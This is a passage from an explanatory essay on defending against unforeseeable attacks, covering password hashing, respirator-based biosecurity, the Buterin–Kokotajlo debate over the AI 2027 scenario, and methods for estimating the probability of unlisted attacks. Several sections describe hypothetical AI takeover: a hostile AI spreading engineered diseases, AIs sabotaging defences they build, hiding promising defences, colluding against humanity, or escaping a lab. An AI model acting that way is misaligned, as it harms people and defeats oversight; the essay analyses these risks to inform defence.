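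With the assumptions written out, you can also see when they fail. A thief who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on their own computer, where the one-second rule doesn't apply. One good graphics card can test 10 billion guesses a second against a fast hash function, so trying all 2⁵⁰ possibilities takes about 31 hours. Careful designers therefore choose deliberately slow hash functions.

### Anything in the air

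The biologist Kevin Esvelt, quoted on Patrick Huie's blog, tells people who plan defences against engineered diseases to assume that the adversary is smarter and richer than they are, has technology they can't imagine, and has already studied their defences. He therefore prefers defences based on physics, such as protective gear that uses air pressure to keep microbes out.

*The Four Pillars*, a 2025 plan from Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team at the funder Open Philanthropy, applies this idea to whole countries. The team accepts that listing every type of pathogen, ranking the types by danger and developing a treatment for each works against natural diseases, but considers it doomed against a determined attacker. Soviet scientists, for example, engineered a strain of plague to resist more than 15 antibiotics, so a treatment for plague might not have worked against that strain. But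 every pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and the lungs are the hardest route to protect.

The plan's main tool is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask that lets through at most about 1 in 100 particles, whatever they are. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one that also filters the air they breathe out, only about 1 in 10,000 particles passes from one to the other. Each mask costs less than $50, so equipping 40 million essential American workers would cost at most $2 billion.

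Masks didn't stop COVID. Snyder-Beattie answered on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States hadn't had enough of them, and that people would take far more trouble over a deadlier disease. This is plausible, but the plan rightly lists it as an assumption. The plan also depends on people having clean places where they can take the masks off to eat and sleep, which it lists as another assumption.

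Mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria made of mirror images of natural molecules, could break the second assumption. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might all fail to recognise them, and they could persist in soil and dust. Someone breathing contaminated dust is protected by only one mask, so the protection factor is 100 instead of 10,000. The plan therefore adds air filters, ultraviolet lamps and disinfecting vapours to make buildings safe.

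The plan also calls for routine sequencing of genetic material, so that a disease that causes no symptoms for years can't infect most of the world unnoticed. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month, so a month's warning requires finding the disease when about 0.1% of people have it. Mirror bacteria would be a problem here too, because the enzymes in ordinary sequencing machines can't read mirror-image DNA. Detecting them would probably require another instrument the plan mentions, such as an electron microscope.

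Attackers could also target agriculture instead of people. A companion post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, puts more than 95% of the risk in attacks on people and less than 5% in attacks on agriculture. But if everyone owned a good mask, an intelligent attacker would have more reason to attack crops, so the 95% estimate applies to a world that doesn't have this defence yet.

### Limiting the damage

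Defenders can also limit how much they lose if an attack succeeds. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI, 2017), concerns a start-up whose drones fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. The security expert asks whether the drones carry only a small part of the company's cash, and whether the company could repay every customer if it lost a whole day's goods. She also asks whether it gives customers paper receipts and reconciles them by hand each day. None of these precautions requires knowing how a thief would fool a drone. Limiting the cash the drones carry limits how much can be stolen, and the receipts would reveal a theft even if the thief had altered every electronic record.

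Social defences can work in the same way. If a bank requires two people to approve every large transfer, it blocks any fraud that relies on persuading one employee, whatever the story. Teaching staff to recognise known scams, by contrast, depends on a list. The bank is assuming that nobody can fool both employees at once. That assumption fails if they both trust the same forged email, just as one flaw reveals all seven keys.

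| Defence | What it covers | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed passwords | Any way of reading the file | Somebody reverses the hash function, or guesses a weak password |
| Respirators | Anything people breathe in | People don't wear them, or have nowhere clean to take them off |
| Routine sequencing | Any pathogen with readable DNA or RNA | The pathogen's genetic material is unreadable, or nobody acts on the result |
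| Limit on each drone's cash | Any theft from a drone | The thief robs all the drones at once |
| Two approvals | Any story that fools one employee | The same trick fools both |

Yudkowsky wants AI developers to design their systems this way. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve quickly enough to become dangerous overnight, he replied that developers shouldn't have to guess. They could build the system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, which would work at any speed as long as the system measured its improvement correctly. He also wants AI systems to use only methods that people have approved, because a list of forbidden methods will miss the ones nobody has thought of.

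### What if both sides have AI?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied the idea to a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published that April. In the scenario's worse ending, an American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes its superintelligence is safe. By mid-2030 a hostile AI controls most of the economy. It infects nearly everyone with a dozen quiet diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

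Buterin objects that only the attacker's technology seems to improve in the scenario, even though people cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant testing by 3 and a mild boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, spreads from each case to about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so this would be just enough to stop it. An engineered disease might be more contagious, and the full factor of 18 requires nearly everyone to have all three protections. But Buterin thinks even an imperfect defence could deter an AI that was already powerful, because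 a failed attack would put its position at risk.

He is also optimistic about computer security. At first, an attacker with a superhuman bug-finding program would have the advantage, but once developers had such programs too, they could find the bugs before releasing their software. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates, but it is weak evidence because the numbers come from a survey by an AI research tool. His better argument against his opponents is that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

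Buterin proposes defending people against manipulation by giving them their own AI systems, which would run on their devices and warn them when someone is trying to deceive them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser nearly as capable as the persuader.

These defences work only if the hostile AI doesn't already control local security forces, can't hack every country's defences at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they need no defences. Buterin therefore prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". The second kind would require a central authority with surveillance powers, which a hostile AI could take over and use.

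### Who builds the defences?

In the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski pointed out that Buterin examined biology, hacking and persuasion one at a time. Demski argued that a superintelligence's actual method would probably be better than any plan people could name.

This is the argument from uncontainability, and it has some force because Buterin's three headings are themselves a list. But his individual defences are broader than Demski's reply suggests. An air filter works without anyone knowing which disease is coming. To get past it, the AI would need an attack that didn't travel through the air, and there are fewer of those than possible diseases.

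Demski also objected that the defences in the scenario would have to come from AI systems, and that the best of those systems would all be on the same side. They could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. He added that even with thousands of AI companies, similar training methods and data could give all their systems the same faults.

Kokotajlo made the same objection to a wearable device Buterin had imagined that would protect people from any infection. If the first superintelligences were hostile and had bought up or outcompeted their rivals, only they would be making such devices, and they would sabotage them where it helped. He also thought armour isn't always practical. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour.

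These objections are more serious than Demski's first one because they apply to every item on Buterin's list. Control of the suppliers would defeat the masks, the sensors and the personal advisers together, just as the flaw reveals all seven keys. Buterin partly agrees, writing that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead of everyone else.

Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that installing physical infrastructure takes years, which slows both an AI takeover and the defences against it. A six-month gap might therefore not decide the outcome. This argument is good when the attacker needs factories or laboratories, but weaker when the attack is through software.

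Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts proposed an excellent defence that the AI had left out, the developers would have reason to suspect the AI.

Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything. He argued that outsiders can list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and OpenAI doesn't adopt them, but few people treat this as proof of bad intentions. OpenBrain's staff would likewise fail to agree on whether their AI was hostile or just had different priorities. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the test could work if the whole company took it seriously. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had pictured a company whose leaders trusted the AI.

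Finnveden expected that several rival AIs, if all were hostile, might join forces against humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't inform on the others for a reward, since people could offer contracts backed by courts. Another reader replied that people couldn't verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence. Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a generous enough offer, even if doing so would save them.

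Yudkowsky pointed out that chatbots had already drawn some people into delusions, and asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand. He doubted that defences appear in time just because the technology for them exists.

Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick victory in his scenario. He also asked Buterin to write an alternative in which the defences work, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on explaining who would build them and when.

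The objection is much weaker for defences that people already have. An AI built in 2030 can't sabotage the design of a respirator that has been in a cupboard since 2026, and Snyder-Beattie gives the shelf life as 20 years. The AI could still tell people they don't need to wear the masks. But in a world like the one Kokotajlo describes, masks, filters and paper records obtained early would be more useful than sophisticated devices people hoped to get later from an AI.

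### Does it make every system look hopeless?

Somebody who looks for doubtful assumptions will find them everywhere, and may conclude that nothing is safe. In *Mickens on Security*, Schneier reposted a joke about this by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all threats into "Mossad or not-Mossad", after Israel's intelligence service. In the joke, a good password will probably protect you from a not-Mossad adversary, but nothing you do will protect you from Mossad.

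Yudkowsky's sequel comes close to saying this seriously. The security expert puts the odds against the drone company at a million to one. She says good advice might multiply the company's odds by five, but she isn't encouraged, because that only changes them to 200,000 to one. For a project that starts with a 15% chance, the same improvement would raise it to about 47%. The arithmetic is correct, and it's a good reason to put effort into projects that already have some chance. But the million is invented, and a reader who applies such odds to every project won't learn which one to choose.

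The expert in the dialogue also claims that people without the security mindset always fail if their system is at all complex. This would be hard to disprove, because if such a system hasn't failed yet, she could answer that nobody has seriously attacked it. She is more convincing when she argues that secure products have fewer features and take longer to build. She estimates that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu can. She says a secure version of a new product will take at least two years longer or 50% longer, whichever is less, and calls even that minimum very optimistic. A competitor that neglects security will therefore often finish first.

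Written assumptions are still useful to someone who rejects these odds. An owner has less to check when a system depends on 3 tested assumptions than when it depends on 30 untested ones, even if neither system is certain to survive.

### Is training an AI like securing a computer?

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that the security mindset is a poor guide to building AI with good values. Machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a secure system. You can often swap two neighbouring layers of a large neural network and lose little performance, whereas adding the salt to a password after hashing instead of before makes the salt nearly useless.

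Quintin Pope mainly argues that training involves no attacker. In computer security, a method that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. If a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it, so the method keeps working. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

Whether 99% reliability is enough depends on how many chances there are to fail. If developers trained 100 powerful systems and each had an independent 1% chance of turning out hostile, the chance that none did would be only 37%.

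Yudkowsky had also anticipated part of the objection. In the dialogue, the expert says the adversary matters less than the optimisation, meaning any process that searches hard for particular results. The algorithm that turned a clock circuit into a radio wasn't hostile, but it still found something its designers hadn't considered. Training likewise rewards whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the scoring. Pope is right that this is milder than an enemy who studies each new defence, so the comparison with computer security exaggerates the difficulty but isn't completely wrong.

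Pope adds that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children. One reply to *My Objections* disagreed, at least for children who are intelligent and think for themselves.

Most of this dispute is about how to build an AI, not how to stop a hostile one that already exists. Pope accepts that users attack the models they talk to and that a bad enough failure in training would create an adversary. Pope finds that machine learning tolerates mistakes, but a defender facing that adversary would have no reason to expect the same tolerance.

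### Not building the adversary

Pope and Yudkowsky agree that the best defence is never to create a hostile AI. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky writes that it is better to make sure an AI never searches for ways to hurt people than to rely on the search finding none. Pope thinks that current methods can probably produce AI that doesn't want to hurt people. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence like that, and conclude that nobody should build one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables and vague theory instead of evidence.

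If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a ban seems the ideal defence because nobody has to list the strategies of an AI that doesn't exist, but it works only if nobody builds one. If ten organisations could do so, and each had a 1% chance per year of secretly breaking the ban, the chance that all ten would comply for 20 years would be only about 13%. A ban therefore needs a way to catch violators early, and it gets harder to enforce if the necessary computers become cheaper.

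Buterin wants to slow superintelligence down, probably through a treaty on the most advanced chips, but he doesn't call for a permanent ban. He notes that some of the technology for checking compliance with such a treaty would also make computers harder to hack. He worries most that armed forces will demand an exemption. Kokotajlo also wants international control. He thinks attackers with advanced AI would generally have the advantage over defenders, but that such control could still be reasonably likely to work.

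The other defences would still be needed under a treaty. Filters take years to install and secure software takes longer to write, so a delay would help with both. If the treaty failed, people would still have whatever they had built in the meantime.

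## Putting a probability on attacks nobody has thought of

How much to spend on masks, filters and other broad defences depends partly on how likely the next attack is to be one that nobody listed. A defender whose probabilities for the listed attacks add up to 100% has given every unlisted attack a probability of zero. The list therefore needs a catch-all entry for "something not on this list", with its own probability.

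Police who search for people lost in the wilderness already assign a probability to everywhere outside the search area, which they call the "rest of the world". *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) describes how planners divide the search area into segments and estimate the chance that the person is in each. Whenever searchers find nobody in a segment, the planners lower its probability and raise all the others, including that of the rest of the world.

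If each search of the whole area has a 50% chance of finding a person who is there, each failed search doubles the odds that the person is somewhere else. Planners who initially gave that a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, will think it more likely than not after three failed searches. If they started at 5%, they will need five. If they started at zero, their estimate will stay at zero however many searches fail.

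According to Hill, searches most often fail to find a lost person in reasonable time because the person had left the search area and the planners didn't widen it soon enough. A defender who gives the catch-all too little probability makes a similar mistake, and will go on looking for a familiar cause long after strange things have started to happen.

### Why won't the car start?

The classic evidence that people make the catch-all too small comes from *Fault Trees* (1978), by the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many out of 100 failures each branch would account for. Other people saw the same diagram with three of its seven branches missing.

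| Branch | Full diagram | Shortened diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Vandalism | 5% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

In the shortened diagram, a faulty starter or ignition belonged under "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram gave a total of 47% to the four branches that this category combined, so people who saw the shortened one should have given it about 47%. They gave it 14% and spread most of the difference over the branches they could see.

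Experienced mechanics did better, but they still raised their estimate for the catch-all by only half as much as they should have, according to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), written for the CIA. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but didn't fully correct for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate the probability of causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure what counts as "other", or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. That trust would be a particular problem for a list of attacks drawn up by respected experts.

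### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general explanation, which is that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. They compare how strong the evidence seems for each description, which the theory calls its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event more likely when its description is "unpacked" into specific possibilities. For example, they think they are more likely to die of "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than of "a natural cause", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming the diseases may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make the possibilities more vivid.

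Suppose an analyst's evidence gives a phishing attack a support of 4 and each of three other attacks a support of 2. If the analyst considers all four separately, phishing gets 4/10, or 40%. But if the analyst groups the other three as "something else" and gives them only half their proper weight, phishing gets 4/7, or 57%, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about phishing.

The discount seems to be larger when the named possibility is well supported. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes a study in which people judged how likely each of five murder suspects was to be guilty. Only one suspect could have done it, yet the probabilities added up to more than 100%, and the excess grew when people read more evidence against every suspect. Similarly, a defender who knows a lot about one attack may neglect the others more than a defender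 who knows little about any of them.

An obvious remedy is to break the catch-all into specific possibilities. Hill tried this with 32 experienced search planners and a fictional missing deer hunter. Planners who considered five ways the hunter could have left the search area raised their probability that he was outside it from 19% to 22% on average. Those who considered five segments inside the area lowered that probability from 16% to 14%. The effect was small, and only 11 of the 32 planners showed it.

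This remedy is less useful against an uncontainable adversary. Hill's planners could see the ways out on a map, but nobody can unpack an attack they haven't imagined. A defender can still unpack the catch-all into assumptions that might fail, such as "nobody else can read the encrypted traffic", without knowing how an attacker would defeat them.

Wisniewski and colleagues found that unpacking can lower the estimate when the named examples are unrepresentative, perhaps because people then think mainly about those examples. If someone unpacks "unknown attacks" into a few absurd ones, their audience may well conclude that unknown attacks are nothing to worry about.

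The probability people give a catch-all entry also depends on how the list is divided. Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) argues that people start by giving every entry an equal share, then don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. A catch-all would start at 25% on a list of four entries and at 5% on a list of twenty. Even leading experts in decision analysis showed this bias. So a defender who thinks of sixteen more attacks may lower the catch-all's probability by far more than those attacks justify. Splitting the catch-all into many entries can also raise its total probability as high as the defender likes.

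### Counting the types seen only once

It would be better to calculate the catch-all from records than to rely on anyone's intuition. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out a way to do this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If n₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once among N cases, the chance that the next case is of a new type is about

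n₁ / N

Suppose a company has recorded 50 security incidents, and 10 types of attack appear only once in the records. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about 10/50, or 20%.

We can see why by setting aside one of the 50 incidents at random and pretending the company had recorded only the other 49. It would look new only if none of the others were of the same type. This is true of 10 of the 50 incidents, so the chance of picking one that looks new is 20%.

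The calculation needs a sensible definition of an attack type. If the company counts all ransomware as one type, it will have few types that occurred once. If it counts every incident as its own type because the details always differ, the formula gives 100%. The estimate covers only the chance that the next attack is a new type, not how much damage it would do.

More seriously, the formula assumes the next incident comes from the same source as the last 50, like another marble from the same bag, but a smarter attacker is a different source. If it knows which attacks the company has prepared for, it can deliberately choose an unlisted one, and the chance of a new type could be close to 100% regardless of past records. If the company has left a familiar route open, that chance could instead be close to zero, because the attacker would have no reason to invent anything.

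There are no records of attacks by a superintelligence, so n₁ and N are both zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The formula is still useful for attacks by ordinary criminals, and 20% is much more than many lists allow for.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Defenders often have an argument that an attack is impossible or extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the probability at the end of such an argument applies only if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

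P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of an AI escaping from a sealed laboratory at one in a million. You think there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the AI has a 5% chance of escaping. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If its engineers improved the laboratory until their own estimate fell to one in a billion, but relied on the same argument, your estimate would hardly change.

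A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They divide flaws into three kinds:

- The calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
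- The model can leave something out. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.
- The theory behind the model can be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactivity heats it.

If a defence relies on a proven limit, the theory is unlikely to be flawed, and the main worry is a flaw in the model. All three kinds of flaw are more likely if the limit is only believed to hold.

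Ord and colleagues applied this to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A safety study for a collider at Brookhaven, New York, put one such risk at less than 2 in a billion per year. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the study's estimate of the risk.

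The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Nobody would be alive to notice if they had, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. Their new estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw didn't reveal any danger. In the formula's terms, P(not A) had become 100%, but P(X|not A) was still tiny.

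P(X|not A) is therefore the hardest number to choose, as Ord and colleagues admit. It is another catch-all, since it is the probability of the disaster if your best account of it is wrong. They suggest reducing P(not A) instead by adding independent arguments. A later study of whether a collider could make a dangerous black hole argued that such black holes would evaporate, that even if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of certain dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. Adding arguments helps only if they don't share a hidden mistake.

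The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but admits a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed, in which case they would put the probability of defeat at 50%. They should then be about 95% sure. Anyone who applies the formula to other people's safety arguments should also apply it to their own predictions of disaster.

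### Six stages of doom

Another way to estimate the chance of an attack is to list the steps it needs and multiply their probabilities. In August 2015 Nate Silver did this for Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to less than 2%.

Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove Silver wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points to late March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Traders had learned from the first four stages that Trump was a stronger candidate than he had looked. Silver's estimate for the last two stages should already have assumed that Trump was strong enough to reach them.

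Yudkowsky argues in *The multiple stage fallacy* that this method can make almost anything look unlikely. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can get a low answer by adding stages. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump already had enough delegates, so the fight never took place.

Suppose a critic says that a hostile AI must escape, get money, obtain a laboratory, make a weapon and avoid detection, and gives each step a 50% chance of success. Multiplying these gives about a 3% chance that the AI completes all five. If the AI has two independent ways to do each step, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance per step rises to 75% and the total to about 24%. If the AI could win without a weapon, the list of steps might be irrelevant.

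Multiplying the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, correctly gives the probability of one route to disaster. It can also show a defender which step is easiest to block, so Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use the method goes too far. The mistake is to treat that figure as the probability of the disaster by any route.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of routes can inflate a probability, just as a long list of steps can shrink one. Suppose somebody lists 100 routes to disaster and you give each a 1% chance because you hesitate to go lower. If the routes are independent, the total comes to about 63%. But if all 100 require the AI to escape first, and it has a 10% chance of escaping, the total can't be more than 10%.

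(Long lists don't always have this effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* describes experiments in which people who saw several pathways to an outcome, with a probability for each, judged the outcome less likely. A small share of participants who gave very low answers caused at least part of the effect.)

A catch-all with no limits is even easier to abuse, because the person making the estimate doesn't have to name any routes. Someone who puts the listed routes at 3% but wants a total of 60% can add 57% for routes nobody has thought of. If critics then block every listed route, the total is still 57%. To prevent this, anyone who uses a catch-all should have to say where its number comes from and what evidence would lower it.

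The problem gets worse when the possible harm is enormous. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens some astronomical harm if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a harm big enough to outweigh your doubts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that concern about AI isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are very far from tiny. People still need a basis for those probabilities.

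Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answered that with no plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if you *don't* drop the pencil, so the two risks cancel out. An unlisted attack has no known mechanism either, but an adversary would be searching for one, so the risks don't cancel out in the same way.

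### Adding a new attack to the list

When somebody discovers a new kind of attack, the defender has to assign it a probability and lower the old probabilities to make room. The ordinary rules of probability don't cover this, because they only redistribute belief among possibilities the defender had already considered. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which lowers the probability of every old possibility by the same proportion.

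Suppose a company thinks the next attack on it will be phishing (50%), a stolen laptop (30%) or a bribed employee (20%). It then learns that attackers could hide malicious code in a software update, and gives this a 10% probability. Under the rule, the other three fall to 45%, 27% and 18%, so phishing is still two and a half times as likely as bribery. The company can't use the rule to work out what probability to give the new attack in the first place.

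Keeping the old ratios isn't always right. An American planner in 1941 who learned that the Japanese could adapt torpedoes for shallow water should have raised the probability of an attack on Pearl Harbor relative to attacks on targets where torpedoes didn't matter. The rule works best when learning of the new possibility gives you no information about the old ones.

In later work, Karni and Vierø added a catch-all for discoveries the person expects to make but can't yet describe. A discovery can lower the catch-all's probability, because one unknown has become known, or raise it, because the person realises how much they were missing. With the Good–Turing formula, an incident of a new type raises the company's estimate from 10/50 to 11/51, or about 22%. If the incident is instead of a type the company has seen several times, the estimate falls to 10/51, slightly under 20%.

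### Using a range

A defender may reasonably feel that no single number is justified. They can instead use imprecise probabilities, keeping every probability that fits the evidence, such as everything from 5% to 40%. Critics reply that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number would be, and that the defender has to act anyway, which will reveal the number they are really using. The ends are somewhat arbitrary, but many actions would be right for any number in the range, so the defender's choice may reveal very little.

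Waiting for a better probability estimate is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986, engineers warned against launching the shuttle in cold weather. They had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

When the probability is a range, one rule for choosing, called maximality, is to reject an option only if some other option does better at every probability in the range. This rule is hard to dispute, but it often leaves more than one option. A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result across the range is least bad. You can also minimise regret by working out how far each option could fall short of the best choice at each probability, then picking the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

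### Spending $20 million

Suppose an electricity company has $20 million to spend on security. It estimates a 10% chance of a serious attack next year, and a successful one would cost $1 billion. With no defences, any attack would succeed, so the expected loss would be $100 million.

The company could spend its whole budget on defences against the attacks on its list. These would stop 90% of listed attacks and no unlisted ones. It could instead spend the whole budget on broad defences, such as manual controls that work when the computers fail. These would stop 60% of all attacks, listed or unlisted.

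It could also split the money. The first $10 million of specific defences targets the most likely attacks and stops 70% of the listed ones, while $10 million of broad defences stops 40% of all attacks. If the two work independently, 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, of listed attacks get through, along with 60% of unlisted ones.

Let q be the catch-all, the chance that an attack is one the company hasn't listed. With the split budget, the expected loss in millions of dollars is

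100 × (0.18 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q)

| How the company spends the $20 million | Expected loss if q = 5% | Expected loss if q = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| All on specific defences | $14.5 million | $46.0 million |
| Half on each | $20.1 million | $34.8 million |
| All on broad defences | $40.0 million | $40.0 million |

The company should buy only specific defences if it is sure that q is 5%, and split the money between specific and broad defences if it is sure that q is 40%. These two plans are equally good when q is about 17%, so to choose between them the company only needs to judge whether q is above or below that figure. Spending everything on broad defences is best only when q is above about 52%.

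If the company can say only that q is between 5% and 40%, maximality rules out spending everything on broad defences, because the split does better throughout the range. The cautious rule favours the split, whose worst expected loss is $34.8 million. Minimising regret also favours the split, which can cost at most $5.6 million more than the best plan, while buying only specific defences can cost up to $11.2 million more.

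So far, q has been the same whatever the company buys. But a capable attacker would look at the defences first, and each listed attack the company blocks gives the attacker another reason to use an unlisted one. If the attacker can always find one, q is 100%. The expected loss is then $40 million with only broad defences, $60 million with the split, and $100 million with only specific defences, the same as with no defences.
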